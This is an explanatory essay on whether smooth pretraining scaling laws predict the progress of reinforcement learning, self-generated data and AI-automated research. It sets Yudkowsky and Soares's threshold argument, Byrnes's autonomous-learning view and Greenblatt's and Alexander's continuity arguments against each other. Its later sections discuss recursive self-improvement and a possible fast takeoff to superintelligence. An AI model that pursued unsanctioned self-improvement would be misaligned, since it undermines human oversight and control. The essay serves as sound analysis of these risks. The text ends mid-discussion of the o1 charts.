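# Does smooth pretraining scaling predict reinforcement learning and AI self-improvement?

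## What smooth scaling in pretraining shows

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from the inputs to its training, such as model size, data quantity or computation. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers found these laws when language models got most of their ability from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Developers have since added another large source of ability, reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. They also train models on model-generated text and have begun to use AI systems to do AI research. Researchers disagree about whether the smooth curves of pretraining help predict the results of these later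 methods. Much of the disagreement depends on which quantity changed smoothly and what it was plotted against.

### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures prediction error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. It would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%, and about 3.0 if it gave each one 5%.

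Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains the usual approximation, $C = 6ND$, for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens of text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, and that a model starts with a loss of 3.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which brings it to 2.67. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.38, and a third to 2.12. This thousandfold increase in compute raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from 5% to 12%. Loss keeps falling as compute grows, but each further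 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which makes the curve easy to extend.

The exponent in this example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in each of three inputs when the other two were plentiful, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and the network's shape (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) hardly mattered. The researchers saw no flattening at the upper end, but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A survey of published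 values in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies report a compute exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a pure power law.

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large an adjustment training makes at each step. The earlier study had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on little data look worse than it was. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4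 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It used the same compute as Gopher, an existing model four times its size, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because human text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the added loss from using a finite model and finite data. A curve with a floor and a curve without one can both fit the same measured range but diverge well beyond it. Loss scaled smoothly in both studies, but the fitted constants, and the advice based on them, depended on the training procedure and the form of the equation.

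A smooth curve fitted after the fact is also weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without looking at partial results, it predicted the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. The report's abstract gives a more cautious ratio of one thousandth, which also covers a forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems.

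The HumanEval forecast was the more ambitious of the two, but it applied only under narrow conditions. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method requires problems that every model in the series solves at least once in many tries, because nobody can estimate the logarithm of a pass rate from zero successes. It therefore excludes any ability that the small models lack altogether. OpenAI acknowledged that performance on a single problem may occasionally worsen with scale and that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". The company also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot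 reproduce the forecast.

### Three claims of smoothness

This record directly supports the claim that loss falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. It does not directly show that benchmark scores rise smoothly with the same inputs, or that capability rises smoothly from year to year, though people often take it as evidence for both. Progress over time also depends on how fast developers add compute and improve their methods. If a laboratory multiplied its compute budget by a hundred in one year, capability would rise suddenly that year even if it scaled perfectly smoothly with compute. Capability could also rise steadily over the years while scaling unevenly with compute, so the claim of steady yearly progress needs its own evidence.

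Benchmark scores can part from loss for a purely arithmetical reason. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, considered a task that gives credit only if every token of the answer is correct. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, an answer of ten tokens is right with probability $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 50% to 80% lifts the score from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the score to 60%. On a test of a hundred questions the weakest of these models would probably score zero, and would seem to have no ability at all. (Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well.)

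In that example the score still follows from the loss, though steeply, so someone who knew the rule could forecast it. Many tasks are less predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a regular relation between pretraining loss and performance. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. The pattern could also differ between models on the same task. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one research group's models but followed a clean line in another's. Some of the irregularity comes from measurement. BoolQ, the only task that Lourie and colleagues found trendless in the second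 group's results, appeared so because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same contrast, based partly on this earlier work. Averages follow smooth curves as models scale, while individual tasks may improve, plateau or degrade. The paper's experiment suggests that irregular changes in task accuracy can still be predictable. Hu and colleagues compared ways of forecasting accuracy on 66 tasks over the last four-fifths of a training run. The conventional method fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy for each task. Even when given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, it was off by 3.56 percentage points on average. A small neural network trained on thousands of accuracy curves from other training runs, and given only the first fifth of each new curve, was off by 1.99 points.

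So knowing a model's average loss exactly does not determine how it will score on a given task. The scores could still be forecast, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to the rigid formulas than to the problem itself. However, their network had many examples of similar training to learn from, and the tasks were all multiple-choice. The conventional curves did about four times worse on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones.

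The best-known argument about single tasks concerns "emergent" abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined as abilities absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. In one example, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on short arithmetic problems stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps come from the choice of metric. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, and in the cases they could re-score, performance improved gradually when partial credit was given. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss improve while accuracy stayed flat, but they thought the choice of metric was an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on classification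 tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. Later evidence gives some support to both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two broad exams began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) showed that models differing only in their random starting point can fall into two separate clusters on a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that small models acquired simple skills abruptly, at points in training that varied with the random start and came earlier, on average, in larger models. The review in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported cases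 but not others, which seems right.

### Reinforcement learning and self-improvement

Most of GPT-4's measured ability came from pretraining, the process that produced its smooth loss curve. OpenAI then applied RL using human judgements of the model's answers, but with and without this RL, the model scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The reasoning models that followed, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, get much of their skill from RL on problems whose answers a program can check.

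In a common version of this training, the developer takes a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math question with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model generates a group of attempts, say eight, and a program scores each attempt one if it is correct and zero if it is not. Training then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of above-average attempts become more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The method then divides these differences by the spread of the scores. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the adjustment.

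In pretraining, the text exists before the model does, and every token supplies a correct answer to compare with the model's prediction. In RL, the model trains on its own attempts, which change as it changes, and a problem is useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. Progress is also measured differently, usually by the pass rate, which is the share of attempts judged correct and cannot exceed 100%. Wolfe describes RL scaling laws as "much messier and bespoke" than those for pretraining. However, OpenAI reported steady gains from additional RL compute with o1, its first reasoning model, and researchers have begun to forecast the results of RL runs from their early stages. According to a passage Wolfe quotes, the RL phase of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between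 o1 and its successor o3.

Self-improvement covers two further loops. In the first, a model generates text or solutions, a filter selects some of them, and the same model or the next one is trained on the selection. In the second, AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors, such as writing code, running experiments or proposing changes to the training method, so better systems may speed up the development of even better ones.

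### Extrapolating within a regime and beyond it

Each of these can be called a regime, meaning a period or method of training in which one source of ability dominates. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated across a factor of ten thousand in compute, but it stayed within one regime because the small models and the large one learned by the same method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a "local empirical model" because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another. Lourie and colleagues point out that even within pretraining, a curve can contain a structural break, where the function that fits one stretch does not apply to the next, and small models then give no basis for predicting large ones.

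Pretraining curves are fitted only to results from pretraining runs, so a good fit alone cannot justify a forecast about RL, self-generated data or automated research, however many orders of magnitude the curves span. The forecaster also needs a reason to expect that whatever made pretraining loss smooth is at work in the new regime, and that the abilities of interest will follow the quantity that stays smooth. If there is no such reason, forecasts about each regime need evidence from that regime.

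## The case that smoothness will not carry over

The case against extrapolating from pretraining to later methods starts with why pretraining loss falls smoothly. On this view, it does so because the text stays the same throughout, every token gives the model something to learn from, and the loss averages over a vast number of small skills. RL, self-generated data and automated research each lack at least one of these features, so pretraining curves are weak evidence about how they will scale. This argument often appears alongside a threshold argument, which holds that a small, smooth change in some underlying quantity can have sudden consequences. The two are easy to confuse, but the threshold argument applies to pretraining as well.

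### Why pretraining loss might be smooth

In a scaling study, researchers train small and large models on samples of the same text, so a larger run works on the same problem with more resources. Each token provides a correction, and a run may include a trillion tokens, so chance has little effect on the final loss. Averaging over skills could explain why the loss curve follows a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list.

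The proposal rests on a few assumptions. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and a larger network gets further down the same list. Finally, the share of predictions that call for the $k$-th quantum on the list falls as a power law:

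$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose that each prediction needs at most one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on the relevant tokens from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a loss of $a$ on the tokens they cover and $b$ on the rest. Adding up $p_k$ for all the quanta it has not learned gives the share of tokens still at $b$, which is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The average loss is therefore

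$$L_n \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss above the floor $a$ falls as a power law in size. Each skill arrives all at once, but the average hardly registers it, because any one skill matters to only a small share of the text.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem built to satisfy these assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law, so the most common appeared far more often than the rarest. When the researchers trained small networks on the mixture, the overall loss fell roughly as a power law in network size, data and training steps. On any single subtask, however,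 a network learned almost nothing below a certain size or amount of data and solved the subtask above it. Overall loss can therefore fall smoothly even when every subtask is learned abruptly.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tested models from Pythia, an openly available family, and found that the loss of the six smallest followed a power law in size with an exponent of 0.083. The largest did not fit, and they left it out of the calculation. Given that exponent, the theory predicts that the frequencies of the quanta fall with an exponent of about 1.08. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is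 compatible with the prediction, but the uncertainty is wide enough to allow many other values.

The loss on individual tokens fits the simple picture less well. It dropped at one model size for some tokens, as the theory would suggest for a prediction that needs one quantum, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions draw on several quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might explain the data more simply. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

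The theory also predicts data scaling poorly. It assumes that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, which implies an exponent for data of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, always smaller than the exponent for model size, $\alpha$. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for size, so the theory predicts 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes a rival model in which the two exponents are equal, but doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

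So averaging over many skills could produce the smooth curves of pretraining, but nobody has established that it does. If it does, that considerably strengthens the regime argument, because $\alpha$ describes how often each skill is useful for predicting human text. A different source of training data could have a different exponent, or no power law at all. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that it may be possible to forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, but this method requires a fixed body of text.

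### What changes in the later regimes

The table compares the regimes on the three features. The entries describe common practice, and particular systems may differ.

| Regime | Does the training data stay fixed? | Does every token give a signal? | Does the measure average over many small skills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, within a scaling study | Yes | Yes |
| RL on checkable answers | No, the model's attempts change as it learns | No, a whole attempt often gets one score | Partly, over the problems the developer chose |
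| Self-generated data | No, each round depends on the previous model | Usually, if the model learns to predict the selected text | Partly, over whatever passes the filter |
| Automated research | No, each result changes what researchers try next | No, an experiment may take days to give one result | Not necessarily, a few discoveries may matter most |

One reason to expect uneven progress in RL is that it lacks pretraining's signal at every token. A model may write thousands of tokens and receive only a mark of right or wrong, and it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about 0.08% of groups of eight contain a success, compared with 57% if it succeeds once in ten. A small improvement, perhaps from practice on other problems, can therefore let the model start learning from a problem that previously taught it nothing, and progress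 on that problem may then speed up. The signal fades again once the model almost always succeeds.

This argument applies to single problems, but developers train on thousands of them. If the problems range evenly from easy to hard, pass rates on some will be rising quickly while others level out, and the average may still rise smoothly. Michaud and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks. In their model, performance on a task improves gradually if the skills it needs are far apart in the order of learning, and sharply if they are close together or if the task needs only one. Averaging might still produce smooth curves in RL, but the data no longer provides the spread of difficulty automatically. The developer chooses the problems, so the spread is partly a design decision.

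Training on self-generated data keeps more of pretraining's structure, because the model usually still learns to predict text token by token. But each round's data depends on the round before, so small, consistent gains or errors can compound. This does not happen in ordinary pretraining, where the model's quality does not affect the text it trains on.

Automated research differs most from pretraining. It has no single loss to plot, and progress may depend on a few unusually valuable ideas. But research also involves many small improvements to code, data and training methods, and a large organization that accumulates them could advance quite steadily. The table therefore supports the claim that conditions change, but it doesn't establish how much each change matters.

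### Uncertainty in both directions

If the conditions that made pretraining smooth no longer hold, a forecaster has less reason to extend the old curves. The new curves could jump upwards, but they could also rise faster, rise more slowly, stop early or remain just as smooth for a different reason.

Some of the clearest statements of the regime argument come from people who use it to predict slower progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel accuses optimists of "laundering the prestige" of pretraining scaling. He argues that pretraining had a clean trend across many orders of magnitude, while RL on checkable answers had no well-fitted public trend to justify confident projections. Researchers have begun to forecast RL runs from their early stages, so the contrast is less stark than he made it, but his objection to using one method's record to justify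 confidence in another still applies. Patel expects AI that learns on the job as well as people do to take another five to ten years. He also expects a series of partial advances that competing laboratories would soon copy, so the first company to make one would not see a runaway gain.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, makes a similar argument. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he argues that the "profound differences" between pretraining and RL suggest that the new era of scaling will also unfold differently. His *How well does RL scale* concludes that RL training scales "surprisingly poorly" and that most of its gains come from letting models reason for longer. He therefore expects less progress from added compute, and longer timelines, than many people had assumed. Patel and Ord may be wrong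 about RL, but their reasoning shows that progress could slow with the shift from pretraining to RL.

Smooth pretraining is still weak evidence that later methods will scale smoothly. Developers apply RL to pretrained models, using similar networks and similar ways of adjusting parameters. If the smoothness came from something these methods share, it may persist. The quantization account of why pretraining is smooth is uncertain, and until the cause is known, nobody can be sure that the later methods have removed it. A prediction of sudden gains needs a further argument, and those who expect such gains have offered several.

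### Smooth inputs and sudden consequences

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a quantity can rise smoothly while its consequences change abruptly at a threshold. Their main illustration is nuclear fission. They grant that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view, and cite the organization METR, which has found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially.

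When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The neutron multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After a thousand generations, a thousand neutrons become, on average, less than one if $k$ is 0.99 and about 21 million if $k$ is 1.01. Adding a little uranium can move $k$ smoothly from one value to the other, and the individual collisions work in the same way at both values.

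The comparison shows that smooth changes in inputs can have drastic results. But fission is also unusually easy to forecast, because physicists know that the threshold is $k = 1$ and can measure how close a reactor is to it. Chains also lengthen conspicuously as $k$ approaches 1. Below the threshold, a single neutron starts a chain of $1/(1-k)$ neutrons on average, which is 10 when $k$ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers are in a much worse position, because they don't know which quantity to measure or what its critical value is.

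Yudkowsky and Soares argue from human evolution that intelligence has such thresholds. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and humans have no special module for engineering. The main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, but a vast gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the same could probably happen with AI, though they do not claim to know when. It might take a model three or four times larger than today's, or a new design and a decade of research.

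A threefold or fourfold increase is small by the standards of AI. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, that is more than five successive fourfold increases. The models became far more useful, but no step opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. The evolutionary case is therefore stronger evidence that a threshold can exist than that any particular increase in size will cross it. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that language and science may have been turning points for humans but might not be for AI, because language models had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that better long-term memory or continuous learning could be the missing piece instead.

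They also expect thresholds to arise from feedback, when AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. This part of their case does depend on a change of regime, because a lower pretraining loss does not by itself improve the method that produces the next model, whereas an AI system that does research might. If each advance made more than one further advance of the same size possible, progress would accelerate like a chain reaction with $k$ above 1. Whether that would happen depends on how quickly advances become harder to find.

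The rest of the threshold argument does not depend on a new training method. Pretraining already has mild thresholds, such as on tests that give credit only when every token of an answer is correct. The argument allows the loss to stay smooth, so a long record of smooth loss curves does not refute it. The fission analogy also gives no reason to expect RL curves to be less regular than pretraining curves. Someone could consistently expect smooth RL curves with sudden consequences, or erratic curves with no serious consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their central claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on thresholds. They treat possible thresholds mainly as a reason to act early.

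### Autonomous learning and a jump after AGI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, expects the break in smoothness to come from a different kind of AI. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he describes a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Byrnes attributes this to a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them.

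The selection can rely on an outside check, such as playing a chess game out to checkmate or running a formal proof through a proof assistant, which is software that verifies it. People can also judge for themselves whether an idea is coherent, an ability that Byrnes calls discernment and that improves with practice. RL on checkable answers depends on outside checks. The resulting skill may carry over to law, business or military strategy, but no program can reliably mark answers in those fields. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that no publicly available model had the whole cycle to a significant degree. For example, a model could detect its own mistake during a conversation, but doing so did not permanently change the model.

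One comment on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* took the opposite view, that capabilities would probably scale "fairly smoothly / predictably" unless AI systems began to improve themselves. Byrnes replied that he had in mind autonomous learning, which he treats as a separate axis of improvement from scaling. He noted that human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without any outside party giving them larger brains or new training data. Language models have improved because people gave them more layers, more data and better training methods. Byrnes also distinguishes autonomous learning from automated AI research, which he compares to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants.

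Byrnes uses this view to answer a well-known objection to the comparison with chimpanzees. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. As Byrnes summarizes Pope's case, humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, and language models already do something similar, so they will not make a similar leap. Byrnes accepts that transmitting ideas matters but thinks Pope leaves out selection and accumulation. He argues that a system without those two abilities can keep up with human knowledge and add to it at the margins, but cannot move far beyond it alone. Pope and Byrnes disagree about which ability caused the human leap, and scaling curves cannot resolve that.

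Byrnes expects rapid progress because he believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and language models lack. In his view, language models gain ability quickly by imitating human text, whereas a system that works things out from scratch must gain most of its ability before it is useful to anyone. He thinks that once such a system can compete at all, it would need little further research to pass human level. He guesses that going from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could take between zero and two years. He also thinks that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. The curves that relate compute to performance in language models would not apply to such a system, because it would learn by a different algorithm.

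The human brain is good evidence that some such algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find one soon or that its early versions will be useless. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has replied to Byrnes that a weaker version would probably come first. Byrnes is also less certain about the speed than his boldest estimates suggest. He considers it possible that a system will keep improving within one training run, as the Go program AlphaGo did, but would bet on something "more gradual than literally a single run".

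One forum commenter expects a jump in AI capabilities without predicting a new algorithm. The commenter argues that progress will be gradual until AI can do research on its own, which they treat as the mark of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sudden gains before then are unlikely, on this view, because different network designs follow similar scaling laws, and hardware and investment change slowly. After AGI, systems that work much faster than people could use the existing hardware more efficiently and reach superintelligence within months. The reasons for expecting gradual progress before AGI and a jump after it are unrelated, so successful forecasts of the first period would be little evidence that the second can be forecast. The commenter makes an exception for RL and self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself, because they could disrupt gradual progress even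 before AGI if they produced much better training data.

This position fits all of the pretraining record, but its claim that the change would be sudden is less convincing. AI systems already write code and run experiments for human researchers, so their speed could begin to affect progress well before any of them can do research alone. The effect would grow as people handed over more of the work. Its size at each stage would depend on how much of the research still had to wait for human decisions or for experiments to finish.

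## The replies that progress stays continuous or that returns diminish

Someone who gives the pretraining curves no weight can still doubt that AI will improve in sudden jumps. Ryan Greenblatt and Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander argue that progress will stay roughly continuous even if the methods behind it change. Toby Ord argues that RL brings steady gains, but at a cost developers cannot sustain. These views are compatible, since progress could be continuous and still slow down.

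### Continuity across changes of method

Byrnes believes that most AI safety researchers expect gradual progress because they expect language models to scale all the way to superintelligence. Greenblatt answered in 2025 that his own view depends little on that expectation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2035, he thought it about 65% likely that language models, with RL on top, would basically have scaled to the full automation of AI research. He could imagine changing that figure to anything between 30% and 90%.

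He gave three other reasons to expect continuous progress. The first is that language models, and machine learning generally, are evidence about how fast later methods will improve. The second is that compute drives progress, so an ability tends to appear first in systems that use a lot of it and later in systems that use less. The leading companies would then probably reach a new ability before a small team with a clever algorithm. The third is that inventors usually produce a poor version of a technology before a good one, which spreads the improvement over time.

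Greenblatt thinks AI could suddenly gain at least two years' worth of overall progress through a change of paradigm or a large advance in algorithms. He equates this jump with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, a measure that treats doubling an algorithm's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the compute. He puts the chance of a jump at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20% at any point before AI becomes far superhuman. That leaves about 10% for the period between the two, which could be short, so the risk per year may well be higher then than it is now.

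He gives only about a 3% chance to something closer to Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This figure assumes that no larger group has built powerful AI first and that other groups are not deliberately holding back.

Ability might not grow smoothly even if effective compute does. Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute now improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance, roughly the gap between an average person and someone better than 84% of people. He can imagine this rising to between four and six standard deviations once AI reaches human level. A 400-fold increase would add about 2.6 standard deviations at the current rate and between 10 and 16 at the higher one. He considers the higher rate unlikely,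 and thinks that even then AI would take months, or perhaps weeks, to pass through the human range.

Without the pretraining record, the argument from language models to later methods is much weaker. RL results would still be evidence, but they may be a poor guide to a method as different as the one Byrnes has in mind. The claim that compute is important has broader support, because Greenblatt also bases it on the rest of machine learning and on general expectations about technology. If compute is important, a small team is less likely to produce a surprise, but ability will not necessarily rise smoothly as compute grows.

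The generalization that crude versions tend to come first still holds, because it is about technology in general, but it doesn't imply a timescale. Byrnes could accept that a crude version will exist and still expect it to attract little notice while language models outperform it, then become superhuman within two years. So the remaining arguments make a jump within days or weeks look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a very large gain within a year or two.

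Greenblatt also points to the huge investment in AI. If progress is gradual, early systems should be valuable enough to attract money, whereas the theory of a sudden takeoff makes almost no prediction about investment. He thinks this evidence favors gradual progress by about two to one. Someone who began at even odds would become 67% confident in gradual progress, while someone 95% confident in a sudden takeoff would still be about 90% confident.

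Another participant accepted that a new paradigm would probably start out crude but still expected its usefulness to jump. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an AI system's answer takes ten minutes. If the system is right half the time, and the person redoes the task whenever it is wrong, the average human time is 40 minutes. It falls to 16 minutes when the system is right 90% of the time, and to just under 11 minutes at 99%. Once people trust the system enough to stop checking, the human time falls to zero, even though reliability has barely changed. Greenblatt's reasons concern the growth of ability, so they do not rule out this kind of threshold effect.

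### New paradigms

Some prominent researchers think human-level AI requires something other than larger language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes two of them, Yann LeCun, who recently left Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an "age of research".

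Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that they are right. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he estimates how long the next paradigm might take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old, so he expects an equally revolutionary idea in about nine years. Applying the same rule to modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, gives sixteen years.

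A common way to make the rule precise is to say that, if the last such advance came $a$ years ago, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

$$P(T>t)=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The chance is 50% when $t$ equals $a$ and 75% when $t$ is a third of $a$. So there is a 25% chance that the next advance will come within three years if it is on the scale of the transformer, or within about five if it is on the scale of deep learning. Alexander gives the same figures, which make the need for a new paradigm a poor reason to dismiss AGI as distant. But the rule ignores nearly everything else that researchers know about the field. Alexander thinks that, if anything, it predicts advances too late, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

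He also argues that laboratories have little reason to risk switching to a new paradigm while adding compute to the old one still produces results. If language models stopped improving, he would expect a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas they already had. Progress would then resume from where it had stopped and continue at the same rate. On this view, the trend in language models could be a good guide even if language models never become AGI.

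Alexander estimates the timing only from the dates of past inventions, so that estimate does not depend on the pretraining curves. His claim about the rate needs more support. Companies will not adopt a method that performs much worse than their current one, which explains why progress would not fall back. But a new method could start well above the old one, or improve at a different speed.

One of Alexander's own points suggests a jump. ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on the transformer, came five years after the transformer was invented, and he attributes most of the delay to the time needed to scale up. A paradigm discovered in 2030 could skip that stage because companies would already have the computers, so gains that took language models five years might come much faster. Greenblatt likewise thinks abundant compute makes a large jump more plausible.

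### The o1 and o3 charts

RL is a recent example of a new source of ability, and public evidence suggests that it did not improve at the old rate. OpenAI introduced o1 with two charts of its pass rate on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. One plots the pass rate against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute the trained model uses on each problem, which grows when the model writes a longer chain of reasoning. Running a trained model is called inference, so researchers call improving performance in this second way inference scaling.

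Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025, revised November) compares how pass rates rise with inference compute and with RL compute. Both trends are roughly straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the pass rate from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. That is about 30 points per tenfold increase for inference and about half as much for RL. At half the slope, climbing from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute for RL, compared with 100 times for inference.

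Small errors in reading the slope change this figure considerably. If the pass rate rises by $b$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points requires $10^{60/b}$ times the compute. A slope of exactly 15 points gives Ord's figure of 10,000. But he read a rise of 33 points over two tenfold increases from the o1 chart, which is a slope of 16.5 points and gives about 4,300.

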